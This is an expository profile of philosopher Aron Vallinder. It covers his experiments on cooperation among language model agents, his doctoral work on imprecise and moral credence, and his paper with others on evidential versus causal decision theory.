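# Aron Vallinder: career and research, from Bayesian epistemology to cooperation among AI agents

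## Career and the move into AI research

Aron Vallinder is a philosopher who now runs experiments on cooperation among AI systems. He describes his background as epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, and decision theory, the study of rational choice. He received his doctorate from the London School of Economics (LSE) in 2018, worked on the ethics of the long-term future at the Forethought Foundation in Oxford, and moved into AI research through a fellowship in the summer of 2024.

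AI researchers know Vallinder mainly for a study with Edward Hughes, then at Google DeepMind, that tested whether groups of language model agents learn to cooperate over successive generations. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Researchers turn it into an agent by treating its output as decisions, in this case about how much of a resource to give away in each round of a game. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2025), Vallinder and Hughes reported that the outcome depended heavily on which company's model they used. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, uses the experiment as a case study. In October 2026, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* added a control condition to address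 a weakness that Vallinder and Hughes had pointed out in their own study.

### Philosophy in London and Oxford

Vallinder began publishing in 2013. That year and the next, he and Erik J. Olsson published three papers in the philosophy journal *Synthese* on trust, assertion and disagreement among people who exchange information. The Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm lists all three on its profile of Vallinder. Olsson is in the philosophy department at Lund University in Sweden, according to STIAS, a South African research institute where Olsson was a resident in 2022. It is unclear how the two came to work together. None of Vallinder's biographies mentions a first degree.

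Vallinder very probably has a master's degree from Oxford, but this is inferred from an author biography that doesn't name him. The biography is on the website of Normative, a company that sells carbon accounting software, according to its *About us* page. The works it lists match Vallinder's: the three papers with Olsson, a 2018 paper that he wrote alone, an LSE thesis from the same year, and a later article in *The Journal of Philosophy*. It also includes a research fellowship at Forethought. The biography doesn't give the subject or year of the Oxford degree. It is also unknown what he wrote for Normative, and when.

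Vallinder wrote his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Variations* (2018), in LSE's Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method, where, according to LSE's *PhD Placement Record*, Richard Bradley and Anna Mahtani supervised him. The thesis collects essays on credence, a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Its title page is dated 1 October 2018, and he defended it that November, according to his profile at the Institute for Futures Studies.

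According to LSE, his first post after the degree was as a research fellow at the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. Global priorities research is the academic side of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The movement took shape in Oxford around 2010, and its supporters have put money and careers into global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. Global priorities researchers, mostly philosophers and economists, study how to use limited resources to do the most good. A typical problem is how to compare a sure benefit to people alive today with a small chance of a very large benefit to people who will live centuries from now.

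William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, led the foundation. Vallinder did research there for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, and according to the institute's profile, most of his own research at Forethought concerned ethical questions about the long-term future. He kept up an interest in the field after he left. In November 2024, when he was already working on language models, he shared on Bluesky the new research agendas of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for the same kind of work.

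The biographies don't give dates for the Forethought post. It began after his doctorate, and the book came out in 2022, so he was presumably there for some of the time in between. The biographies also don't include when he left or what he did between then and June 2024. None of them mentions management duties, at Forethought or anywhere else. They describe him as a research fellow, affiliate and independent researcher.

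Vallinder's other institutional tie is to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where he has been an affiliate of the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Campbell and Torpman (2023), in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, describe the institute as an independent research foundation funded by the Swedish government and outside grants. Its researchers come from several disciplines. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, present the center as a project that charts paths to possible futures and looks early at topics of long-term importance. Their paper is an example of this work and deals with the hypothesis that humanity is passing through a period of unusually high extinction risk. Neither the year Vallinder became an affiliate nor what the affiliation involves is public.

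### The 2024 fellowship

Vallinder described his change of field in *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast that Nathan Labenz recorded with him and Hughes in January 2025. He said he had long been interested in AI and AI safety, but mostly as "a curious observer". He did his PhD in philosophy and a few years later began to read widely about cultural evolution. Eventually he wondered whether the two interests might be connected, though for a while this remained "idle speculation".

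Cultural evolution is change over time in socially transmitted information. Vallinder told Labenz that culture in this sense includes anything people learn from one another that can affect their behaviour, from language and religious practice to cooking techniques. It evolves because cultural traits vary, people inherit them from teachers and friends as well as parents, and some spread more than others. He singled out the problem of choosing whom to copy. People can copy the best hunter when skill is easy to see, but skill is often hard to see, so they copy people with prestige or do what the majority does.

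A post from November 2023, seven months before the fellowship began, gives this account some support. In it, Vallinder linked to his reading notes on a paper by Yiu and colleagues about what children can do that language models cannot (yet). Yiu and colleagues proposed thinking of such models as a new cultural technology, a means of passing on what people already know, rather than as individual agents. Vallinder found the perspective interesting, but remarked that "yet" might turn out to be the key word. So he was already thinking about language models in connection with culture, though as a reader and without a project of his own.

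The project was part of the PIBBSS fellowship. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is a research initiative that brings people from fields such as biology, philosophy and the social sciences into AI safety. Its summer fellowship pairs researchers, usually with at least a doctorate, with mentors who already work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The 2024 round was the third. According to PIBBSS, it opened with a retreat, followed by three months, from June to September, at LISA, a shared workplace for AI safety researchers in London. Fellows reported on their progress throughout and presented their results at a final symposium. PIBBSS dropped the closing retreat held in earlier rounds because of its budget.

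Vallinder was on a track for cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together and with people for mutual benefit. The track is supported by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in that area. His mentor was Hughes, who advises the foundation and trained as a theoretical physicist. Hughes's doctorate, from Queen Mary University of London, was on how string theory can help to describe the scattering of particles. At the time of the interview, Hughes had been at Google DeepMind for almost eight years. He now describes his posts there as past, but LSE, where he is a visiting fellow, still lists him as a staff research engineer at the company.

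The original plan was broader than the published study. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes the aim as finding the conditions under which stable norms of cooperation and coordination evolve in populations of language model agents, with public goods games, coordination games and other economic games as test cases. (In a public goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone.) The study Vallinder and Hughes published uses only the donor game, in which one player gives up resources and the recipient gets a multiple of the gift. They left public goods games for future work. Narrowing the scope seems sensible for a three-month project, though it leaves the original question largely open.

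Hughes said in the interview that Vallinder had done most of the hands-on work. He also stressed that the experiments needed little equipment, just Google Colab, a service for running code in a web browser, and some credits to pay for access to the models. This helps explain how a philosopher without a record in machine learning could finish them so quickly. Vallinder announced the paper on 16 December 2024, about three months after the fellowship ended. A three-page version followed in May 2025 at AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents, in Detroit.

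PIBBSS's retrospective lists twelve fellows and highlights the work of six, including Vallinder. The organisers wrote that he had shown the viability of applying ideas from cultural evolution to AI systems, and they called the result "solid research progress aligned with his existing trajectory". That phrase is slightly less enthusiastic than what they wrote about some of the others. They said that one fellow's move from biomedical research into AI safety had high counterfactual value, meaning that it would probably not have happened without the programme, and they made a similar claim about a mathematician from Toronto.

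Vallinder credits the fellowship with more, telling Labenz that it "really enabled me to do something I wouldn't have otherwise". Both parties had reason to speak well of the program, since PIBBSS was inviting applications for its next round and thanking its funders, and Labenz had asked Vallinder what he would tell people thinking of applying. Still, their judgments are fairly easy to reconcile. The 2023 post suggests that his reading and the question came before the fellowship, so in that sense the project did continue something. But the publications on his profile at the institute are all philosophy, and his move from reading about the subject to running experiments on it coincided with the fellowship. His own word is probably the best evidence of whether he would have run the experiments anyway.

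### Affiliations since the fellowship

After the fellowship, Vallinder gave a Foresight Institute seminar titled *Cultural Evolution and Cooperation in AI Agents*, where he presented the first findings and argued for more extensive tests of how AI agents behave in groups. The institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, had helped fund the 2024 fellowship. The seminar announcement has the fullest biography of him but gives no year. The other descriptions of his position are shorter and do not all agree.

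| Source | Date | Position given |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Futures Studies | Undated | Research fellow at the Forethought Foundation |
| Preprint of the donor game study | December 2024 | Independent |
| Cognitive Revolution | Early 2025 | Independent researcher and PIBBSS fellow |
| Vallinder and Hughes | May 2025 | PIBBSS, Stockholm |
| LSE | Undated; the table runs to 2025 | Affiliated researcher, Mimir Center |
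| Foresight Institute | Undated; after the fellowship | Independent researcher; Mimir Center affiliate; earlier at Forethought |
| Vallinder, own website | Undated; links to the 2024 study | Researcher on language model agents; earlier at Forethought |

The entry from the Institute for Futures Studies is almost certainly out of date. The institute's list of Vallinder's publications stops at 2018, while his own website must be from December 2024 or later because it links to the paper. His website refers to Forethought in the past tense. Forethought, which now concentrates on the consequences of advanced AI, also doesn't list him among the fourteen team members on its *About us* page.

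The affiliations "Independent" and "PIBBSS" conflict less than they seem to. Academic authors often list the organisation that supported a piece of work, regardless of who employs them when it is published, and the fellowship had ended eight months before the conference. Vallinder may instead have joined the affiliate programme for longer research that PIBBSS has run since January 2024, which would explain the affiliation in the conference paper equally well, but neither he nor PIBBSS mentions this.

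It is less clear whether Vallinder is still affiliated with the Mimir Center. LSE lists the affiliation as his current position, but Karim Jebari, who led the center, writes about it in the past tense, saying that he "recently led" the project and that it "explored" issues relevant to the long-term future. If the center has closed, Vallinder's affiliation may have ended, and LSE's entry would then be out of date as well.

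No dated source gives Vallinder's position in 2026. In the interview he said that he and Hughes planned to continue "lots of work in this vein", and on his website he still invites people who want to work on cooperation among language model agents to write to him. In July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation listed him among the recent fellows on its track, but did not name an employer.

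## Doctoral work and early papers on rational belief

Before he worked on language models, Vallinder mostly wrote about how confident people should be in their beliefs and how that confidence should change. He started from Bayesian epistemology, the theory that rational degrees of belief obey the probability axioms and change by fixed rules in response to new evidence.

Under the axioms, no credence is below 0, a claim that must be true gets credence 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Someone with credence 0.3 in rain tomorrow and 0.1 in snow should have credence 0.4 in one or the other, assuming that it can't do both. The main rule for changing credences is conditionalization. A person who becomes certain of E, and learns nothing else, should replace their old credence in A with P(A and E)/P(E), their old credence in A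 given E. For example, someone who learns that a fair die landed on an odd number should raise their credence that it landed on 1 from 1/6 to 1/3.

Some experiences don't make anyone certain of anything. In an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, someone looks at a cloth by candlelight and thinks it is green, though it might be blue or violet. Under Jeffrey's version of the rule, the observer first changes their credences in the colours, say to 0.8 for green, 0.19 for blue and 0.01 for violet. Their credences conditional on each colour stay the same, and every other credence becomes an average of these, weighted by the new credences in the colours.

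Each of the three essays in Vallinder's thesis changes one part of this picture. The first replaces the single number with a set of probability functions, the second extends credence from empirical claims to moral ones, and the third allows people to become aware of claims that had never occurred to them. The earlier papers with Olsson keep the standard picture and examine how well groups of people who fit it would perform.

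### Simulations of people who share information

*Norms of Assertion and Communication in Social Networks* (Olsson and Vallinder 2013) is about when a person may assert something. Some philosophers require certainty, while others require only high probability. Olsson and Vallinder proposed judging such rules by their effects. On their view, the best threshold for assertion is the one that would bring a community closest to the truth if everyone followed it.

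Following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, they measured a group's closeness to the truth by its average credence in the true answer. In their illustration, four people have credences of 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.20 in a true claim. After they share information using a particular practice, their credences are 0.70, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80. The average rises from 0.55 to 0.75, so the practice scores 0.20 on this occasion, even though the third person is now further from the truth. The value of a practice is its average score over many applications.

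The people in the model want to know whether a claim p is true. At any moment, each has a fixed chance of getting a result from their own inquiry, and each result has a fixed chance of being correct. They may also hear from others through one-way links, and each link has a threshold for assertion. At a threshold of 0.9, the speaker asserts p only if their credence in p is at least 0.9 and denies it only if their credence is 0.1 or less.

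In the model, listeners don't know how reliable their sources are, so they assign probabilities to the possible levels of reliability. Suppose a listener has credence c in p and expects a source to be right with probability t. If the source asserts p, the listener's new credence is ct/(ct + (1 − c)(1 − t)). With c = 0.6 and t = 0.8, this is about 0.86. With t = 0.3 it falls to about 0.39, because an assertion from someone who is usually wrong is evidence against p. Listeners also revise their trust as reports come in. They treat their sources as independent, which Olsson and Vallinder defend as a plausible default in human reasoning. But this means that two people who repeat what they heard from a third count as two pieces of evidence.

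Olsson and Vallinder varied the threshold in computer simulations and changed the other conditions to test whether the results held. Requiring certainty was best in the limit of inquiry and communication, but a lower threshold did better in less idealised cases, probably because a strict rule prevents errors from spreading but also keeps people quiet when they have useful evidence to share. The results give each side of the dispute some support. But a defender of the certainty rule could object that a policy's benefits to a community don't settle what entitles one person to make an assertion.

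Another paper, Vallinder and Olsson's *Do computer simulations support the Argument from Disagreement?* (2013), used simulation to test an argument in ethics. The argument is that moral disagreement is so widespread and persistent that moral facts must have no influence on moral opinions, perhaps because there are no such facts. Gustafsson and Peterson had supported it in *A computer simulation of the argument from disagreement*, where even a slight influence from moral facts quickly produced consensus. They used a model from Hegselmann and Krause, in which people repeatedly move towards the average of opinions close to their own. Vallinder and Olsson ran similar simulations in Laputa, a program Olsson had developed with Staffan Angere, and found considerably less support for the argument. So how quickly opinions converge depends a good deal on how a model represents people's responses to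 one another, and real disagreement is weaker evidence about moral facts than the first simulation suggested.

The third paper, which the Institute for Futures Studies lists as *Trust and the value of overconfidence* (2014), uses a Bayesian approach to examine trust in social networks and whether overconfidence can have value.

### Imprecise credence and belief inertia

Everyone in the assertion model has an exact credence, but exact credences are often hard to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of a temperature rise of more than four degrees by 2080. If 0.75 seems a reasonable credence in such a rise, it is hard to explain why 0.75001 would be worse.

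The philosopher James Joyce argues that in such cases an exact number goes beyond the evidence. Suppose that one urn contains fifty black and fifty white marbles, and a second contains marbles of unknown colours. For the first, credence 0.5 in drawing black is clearly right. For the second, a traditional answer is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. It is 1/2 if they are "black" and "not black", and 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour terms of English. Joyce instead proposes an imprecise credence, represented by a set of probability functions that should include every function compatible with the evidence. When new evidence arrives, each function changes by conditionalization.

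But such a set may be too large to learn from. For a coin of unknown bias, for example, the set of priors (the probability functions held before any evidence) might contain every Beta(a, b) distribution. A person with one of these distributions starts with credence a/(a + b) that the next toss will be heads, and after h heads in n tosses has credence (a + h)/(a + b + n). It is as if the person had already seen a heads and b tails before the first toss.

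If the coin lands heads 100 times in 100 tosses, Beta(1, 1), which treats every bias as equally likely, gives the next head a probability of 101/102. Beta(1, 9899) gives it 101/10,000. Both probabilities have risen, the second by a factor of about a hundred. But for any number c between 0 and 1, the distribution Beta(1, 101(1 − c)/c) gives exactly c after these tosses. The evidence therefore hasn't narrowed the set's range of probabilities for the next head, which still covers everything between 0 and 1.

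This is called belief inertia. Joyce accepts it for the coin because, he argues, someone who knows nothing about the bias also has no settled view of how the tosses should change their opinion. For those who disagree, he mentions the possibility of excluding priors that rule out a range of biases entirely or start too close to 0 or 1. Vallinder proved that this doesn't work. Suppose every prior must start between 0.1 and 0.9. Beta(120, 880) starts at 0.12 and reaches only 0.2 after 100 straight heads. Other priors in the set stay as close to 0.1 as one likes, so the lower end of the range never moves.

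Vallinder's example of a set that would allow learning appears to be mistaken. He requires a to lie between b/m and mb for some fixed number m. This only keeps the starting credence between 1/(m + 1) and m/(m + 1), the kind of restriction he has just proved inadequate. Beta(120, 880) satisfies it when m is 9. A limit on a + b would work, because it limits how much imaginary past evidence a prior can contain. If a + b can't exceed 10, every member of the set gives the next head a probability above 0.9 after the 100 tosses. The mistake doesn't affect the main argument, since a follower of Joyce would still have to explain why the evidence supports that limit.

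The coin is an artificial case, and one might be willing to live with inertia there. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* (2018), the journal article behind the first essay, Vallinder argued that the problem affects nearly every belief. The argument has five premises:

1. A rational person's set contains all and only the probability functions that are compatible with the evidence.
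2. Compatibility is objective, so it doesn't depend on who is judging.
3. The requirement also applies to the prior set. Nobody ever actually starts from such a set, but it represents how a person would interpret any evidence, and all later sets follow from it by conditionalization.
4. Without evidence, only weak constraints on priors are legitimate. Credences should match known chances and the opinions of known experts, respect physical symmetries, and perhaps never be 0 for something possible.
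5. In practice, people can't use chances, symmetries or experts to narrow a credence that starts out maximally imprecise.

The first four premises imply that the prior credence in any claim that could be true or false spans the whole range from 0 to 1. For example, nothing fixes the credence that a coin has any particular chance of landing heads, although knowing that chance would fix the credence in heads.

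The fifth premise rules out ways of improving on this. Observed frequencies don't reveal the chance, as the coin example shows. A coin's symmetry helps only someone who already knows that its size and the time of day make no difference. That knowledge comes from physical theories, and the prior credence in those is also maximally imprecise. Deferring to an expert requires knowing that the person is an expert, and the expert must have solved the same problem. The conclusion is global belief inertia, which means that credence in a claim stays maximally imprecise unless the evidence logically entails the claim or its negation. A few comparisons of likelihood still hold, such as that four heads in a row are more likely than five, but most ordinary ones don't.

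Vallinder admits that the result is hardly surprising given such strong assumptions. It seems to depend mostly on the fourth premise. He thinks Joyce can't easily reject that premise, because any stronger constraint on priors would favour some possibilities without evidence, which is Joyce's own objection to precise credences.

He considers several ways to avoid the problem. One is to discard functions that gave a low probability to what then happened. But the order of the evidence can then affect the result, the set may end up empty, and the evidence alone doesn't justify discarding anything. Another is to insist that some sets of priors are simply rational and others aren't. Vallinder replies that anyone who claims this should at least show that none of the permitted sets leads to widespread inertia.

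He finds two other routes more promising. The first lets people choose their prior set, within limits, so that imprecision is permissible but not required. How far they go beyond the evidence is then partly a matter of taste. The second adds structure to the set, for example by giving each function a weight that changes with the evidence. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, a person could then be more confident that the probability of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it is above 0.6, even if the set still includes both possibilities.

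The most direct published reply is *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* (2024), which appeared in the same journal. It accepts that inertia creates a dilemma for views like Joyce's and recommends the philosopher Henry Kyburg's system instead, which bases probabilities on known frequencies. According to the paper, this system avoids inertia in a very broad range of circumstances and is generally compatible with following the evidence. The paper still allows that imprecise Bayesianism is often a more practical way to compute changes of belief.

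Two other papers deal with inertia more generally. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) proposes rational requirements on the set of credence functions as a whole, an alternative to Vallinder's fourth premise, which applies each constraint to one function at a time. In a 2022 draft, *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Seamus Bradley argues that belief inertia isn't an issue for a large class of imprecise credences. If he is right, the problem comes from particular choices of the set, and what justifies a better choice is still an open question.

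### Credence in moral claims

A person can know all the relevant facts about factory farming and still be unsure whether eating meat is wrong. In an example from the thesis, someone has credence 0.9 that animal welfare doesn't matter morally and 0.1 that it does. Eating meat has value 15 on the first view and −100 on the second, while abstaining has value 10 on both. Weighted by credence, the expected value is 3.5 for eating meat and 10 for abstaining, so abstaining is the better option even though the person thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter.

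This calculation assumes that moral credences are probabilities and that the numbers from the two views are on the same scale. Vallinder's second essay is about the first assumption, but the second assumption turns out to matter too. He takes three standard arguments that credences in empirical claims must obey the probability axioms and checks whether they also work for moral claims.

Representation theorem arguments usually start from preferences. If a person's preferences meet certain conditions, one can describe the person as maximising expected utility relative to a particular probability function. Defenders argue that rationality requires people to meet those conditions, and therefore to have probabilistic credences. Preferences are a poor guide to moral belief, since someone who spends £20 on dinner may well think it would be better to give the money away. The philosopher Stefan Riedener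 therefore starts from judgments about which option is morally better given one's uncertainty.

Vallinder's main objection is that these theorems produce a common scale of value along with the probabilities, and many moral theories can't be placed on such a scale. For Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help a stranger, but it makes little sense to ask which difference is larger. Some comparisons across theories seem possible. For example, utilitarianism and a variant that ignores Richard Nixon's well-being presumably agree on how much everyone else matters. But influential theories are rarely so closely related, and an argument restricted to comparable theories would leave out some of the most prominent ones. Vallinder concludes that someone who accepts the probability axioms only because of this argument could reasonably reject them for moral claims.

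Another kind of representation theorem avoids the objection by starting from judgments that one claim is at least as likely as another. Its most doubtful condition is completeness, which requires people to have a view on how every pair of claims compares. Physicists know Planck's constant to at least ten significant figures, but nobody is likely to find the exchange rate between happiness and equality that precisely. Vallinder therefore requires only that people could fill the gaps in their judgments without contradicting themselves. A set of probability functions can represent such judgments, so the argument supports imprecise credences while still permitting precise ones.

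A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Someone with credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation would pay 60p for each of two £1 bets, spending £1.20 to get back £1. One difficulty with moral bets is that no one can settle them, but Vallinder replies that the same is true of bets on the distant future of the universe. Another is that the moral value of money may depend on which moral theory is true. He answers this with the philosopher David Christensen's imaginary agents who care only about money, whose losses reveal a fault in their beliefs. The argument then assumes that a person can rationally evaluate bets in a way that conflicts with their moral convictions.

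Accuracy arguments for the probability axioms don't rely on bets. If a person has credence 0.6 in both a claim and its negation, the squared distances from the truth add up to 0.52, whichever is true. With credence 0.5 in each, they add up to only 0.50. Likewise, for any credences that violate the axioms, there are alternatives that satisfy them and are more accurate whatever the facts are.

Moral claims pose a problem for both arguments. If the true moral theory is true in every possible world, then anyone less than certain of it could face a guaranteed loss, and certainty in it would always be most accurate. But being unsure about ethics isn't irrational in the way that self-contradiction is. Vallinder adopts a solution from his supervisor, Anna Mahtani, who counts a loss as guaranteed only if it occurs under every interpretation of the non-logical words. He extends her test to accuracy.

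His overall answer is a qualified yes. It assumes that moral claims can be true or false, which some philosophers deny, and it fits imprecise credences better than precise ones. The arguments are also in tension, since some philosophers think that accuracy arguments rule out imprecise credences altogether. The conclusion is consistent with the first essay, which argued against a theory that requires a certain kind of imprecision, because here Vallinder only needs imprecision to be permissible.

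### Reflective equilibrium and new ideas

In the third essay, Vallinder asks how moral credences should change. Conditionalization covers some cases, because the opinion of someone with good judgment can be evidence, as can a feeling of guilt for a person who thinks that guilt reliably indicates wrongdoing. Vallinder also cautiously suggests that moral theories have track records. Bentham used utilitarianism to argue for women's rights and the decriminalisation of homosexuality, while Kant defended several positions that most people now reject.

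But conditionalization only redistributes credence among claims that a person already has in mind. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up connected to an unconscious violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. Before reading about the case, most people had no credence, not even an imprecise one, about whether they would have to stay connected. Reading about it brings that new claim to mind, a change Vallinder calls awareness growth.

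He argues that reflective equilibrium depends on such changes. In this method, which John Rawls named, people adjust their judgments about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. Suppose someone thinks it was wrong to order steak yesterday and that saving a drowning child would be obligatory. Looking for what these judgments have in common, the person thinks of the principle that an act is permissible if and only if it maximises happiness. Then the person hears of a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, and begins to doubt the principle. Both the principle and the surgeon case were new to the person, who had no existing credence about either to update.

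Vallinder grants a possible objection, that most adults already know the main moral theories, but points out that people still meet new cases and new versions of old theories. Utilitarians, for instance, may never have considered whether pleasure includes wanting something or only liking it.

Philosophers and economists have proposed rules for awareness growth, but these are weaker than conditionalization. One of them, reverse Bayesianism, requires people to keep the ratios between their old credences unchanged. Orri Stefánsson and Katie Steele offer a counterexample. Your partner claims to be working late, but you see them enter your best friend's house and suspect an affair. Then someone suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party for you. It seems reasonable for your credence in an affair to fall by a larger proportion than your credence that your partner is overworked.

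Richard Bradley, Vallinder's other supervisor, proposes a weaker rule, that credences in old claims should stay the same when a new idea only divides the old possibilities more finely. Moral principles do this in Vallinder's model, since each is a more specific claim that entails the judgments it explains. But if the old credences could never change, principles and judgments could not be adjusted to fit each other. Vallinder therefore suggests that the person first add the principle without changing any old credence, and later revise the judgments after thinking about it.

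If a principle entails a judgment in which someone has credence 0.8, the probability axioms allow any credence in the principle from 0 to 0.8. Two people with identical credences could think of the same principle and give it credences of 0.05 and 0.7. Vallinder's definition of equilibrium for credences is also permissive. It requires that the credences fit the axioms and that the person has considered both judgments and principles, so someone whose credence is evenly split among ten very different principles would qualify. He suggests that one could also require a high and stable credence in a single principle, but doesn't develop the idea.

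At the end of the thesis, Vallinder uses this freedom to give a new answer to the argument from disagreement, the subject of one of his papers with Olsson. If rational people can draw different conclusions from the same new idea, then we should expect persistent moral disagreement even if there are moral facts. It is uncertain how much this explains. Philosophers who have known the same theories and cases for decades still disagree, and the essay doesn't show that their disagreements began when they first encountered those theories and cases.

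## Research on decision theory and the long-term future

At the Forethought Foundation, Vallinder moved from studying what people should believe to studying how they should act, especially when their choices affect people who are far away or not yet born. Part of this work was for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which argues that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In the book's online *End Notes*, MacAskill says that he and Vallinder created the framework the book uses to assess long-term effects, and that Teruji Thomas of the Global Priorities Institute developed it further.

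Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) thank Vallinder and Pablo Stafforini, among others, for "invaluable assistance" in composing *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*. Vallinder isn't one of its nine research contributors, and it is unclear which parts he worked on. The agenda is mainly about longtermism, defined there as the view that differences in value between the actions available today depend primarily on their effects on the very long-term future. It also covers general problems in setting priorities, including problems in decision theory, the field of Vallinder's main paper from these years.

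### Newcomb's problem with lives at stake

*The Evidentialist's Wager* is by MacAskill, Vallinder, Caspar Oesterheld, Carl Shulman and Johannes Treutlein. It came out as a working paper in 2019 and in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2021. MacAskill came up with the central argument, according to a note in the preprint. Vallinder developed it further and led the writing, while the other three had each discovered it independently.

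"The Evidentialist's Wager" opens with a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. You can take two boxes, A and B, or only B. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A highly reliable predictor has already put ten doses in box B if she expected you to take it alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the action likely to cause the best outcome. Nothing you do now can change what is in box B, and taking both boxes gets you one more dose either way, so you should take both. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the action that gives the best evidence of a good outcome. Taking only box B is strong evidence that it contains ten doses. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected number of doses under EDT is 9.9 for taking B alone and 1.1 for taking both.

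CDT has more supporters among decision theorists. MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless argue that an altruistic person should usually follow EDT, even if they think CDT is much more likely to be correct. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody should be certain of CDT, because intelligent and well-informed experts still defend EDT.
2. The universe probably contains, now or in the future, very many people who reason as you do and face similar choices. Your decision is evidence about theirs, so EDT counts the doses they get as well. CDT ignores them, because you have no causal influence on what they do.
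3. When one theory has much more at stake than another, and your credences in the two aren't very different, you should hedge by choosing the option that is best according to the high-stakes theory.

Altruism matters for the second premise because someone who cared only about the doses in their own boxes would have no reason to count anyone else's.

A simplified example, which isn't from the paper, shows how the premises combine. Suppose the predictor is perfect. An open box holds enough aid to save one life, and a closed box holds enough to save ten, but only if you leave the open one. According to CDT, you save one more life by taking both boxes. According to EDT, you save nine more by taking only the closed box. If N people, including you, face this choice and all decide alike, the gain is 9N lives according to EDT but still one according to CDT. If your credence is p in EDT and 1 − p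 in CDT, and you weight each theory's gain by your credence in it, you should take only the closed box when 9Np is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is greater than 1/(9N + 1). This threshold is 10% when N is 1 and about 0.11% when N is 100.

The paper's figures allow for an imperfect predictor and much weaker similarity. With 99% reliability, 8.8 doses are at stake for EDT and one for CDT. A person with only 1% credence in EDT should then take one box if correlations with other people multiply EDT's stakes by more than 11.25. About 1,025 other people would be enough if your taking one box raised the probability that each of them does so by one percentage point.

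The authors compare this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length, and far more life is possible if people settle space or become digital. But only some of these possible people would face a choice of this kind. The authors accept that reasonable people will disagree about how many agents are correlated and how strongly, but they regard their own assumptions as conservative.

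### Hedging and comparing the stakes

The third premise is controversial, since one could say that people should follow whichever decision theory is correct. The paper gives several cases where that answer seems inadequate. In one, box A holds $0.98 million, box B holds $1 million or nothing, and the predictor is 99% reliable. EDT is indifferent, because both choices have an expected value of $0.99 million, while CDT favours taking both boxes by $0.98 million. Even someone with 90% credence in EDT should apparently take both, since they lose nothing if EDT is right. If box A is empty instead, CDT is indifferent and EDT strongly favours taking only B. Neither theory alone can explain why both choices seem clearly right.

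In another case, a book from the year 10,000 reveals the correct decision theory and costs $5. Both theories imply that you shouldn't buy it, because each already gives an answer to the problem and the $5 would be wasted. Yet with lives at stake, it would seem reckless not to buy it.

People's intuitions also seem to depend on the stakes. If the sure box holds a stick of gum and the uncertain one may hold a million doses of the cure, giving up the gum seems sensible. If the sure box holds the million doses and the uncertain one may hold the gum, giving up the sure box seems reckless. In both cases, EDT recommends taking only the uncertain box, and CDT recommends taking both. The authors also mention a study they ran with others, in which participants were more likely to take one box when more was at stake for EDT than for CDT. This is some evidence that people hedge, but it doesn't establish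 that hedging is rational.

Weighing up decision theories also leads to a regress. It requires a second-order theory, and one presumably shouldn't be certain of that either. Uncertainty about second-order theories calls for a third-order theory, and so on. One second-order option is to follow whichever decision theory one has most credence in, which rules out hedging. The authors assume that the regress has some solution and call it an open question whether people ought to hedge. They therefore conclude only that if people ought to hedge, they should generally do what EDT recommends.

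Hedging also requires a common scale for the two theories' stakes. In his thesis, Vallinder had argued that many moral theories can't be placed on one. The problem is easier here, because EDT and CDT don't have to disagree about how good any outcome is. Both multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results:

- EDT: the sum of P(O | A) × V(O), where P(O | A) is the probability of outcome O given that you do A.
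- CDT: the sum of P(A ⇒ O) × V(O), where P(A ⇒ O) is the probability that O would happen if you were to do A.

The authors propose using the same values, V, in both theories. This seems clearly right for an altruist who takes these values from a moral theory. Some decision theorists instead derive values from a person's preferences. For them, the authors adapt a theorem by James Joyce, the philosopher whose view of imprecise credence Vallinder had criticised. The theorem covers both theories, and it lets the authors match the two theories' values by looking at preferences under a trivially true supposition, where the difference between causes and evidence disappears.

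One might object that this scale is biased in favour of EDT. The paper compares it with a scale for two versions of utilitarianism, one that adds up welfare and one that averages it. That scale is set so that both versions give welfare the same value in a world with one inhabitant. In a world of n people, an extra unit of welfare for everyone then matters n times as much on the adding version as on the averaging version. Some philosophers reject that scale because the stakes are never higher on the averaging version.

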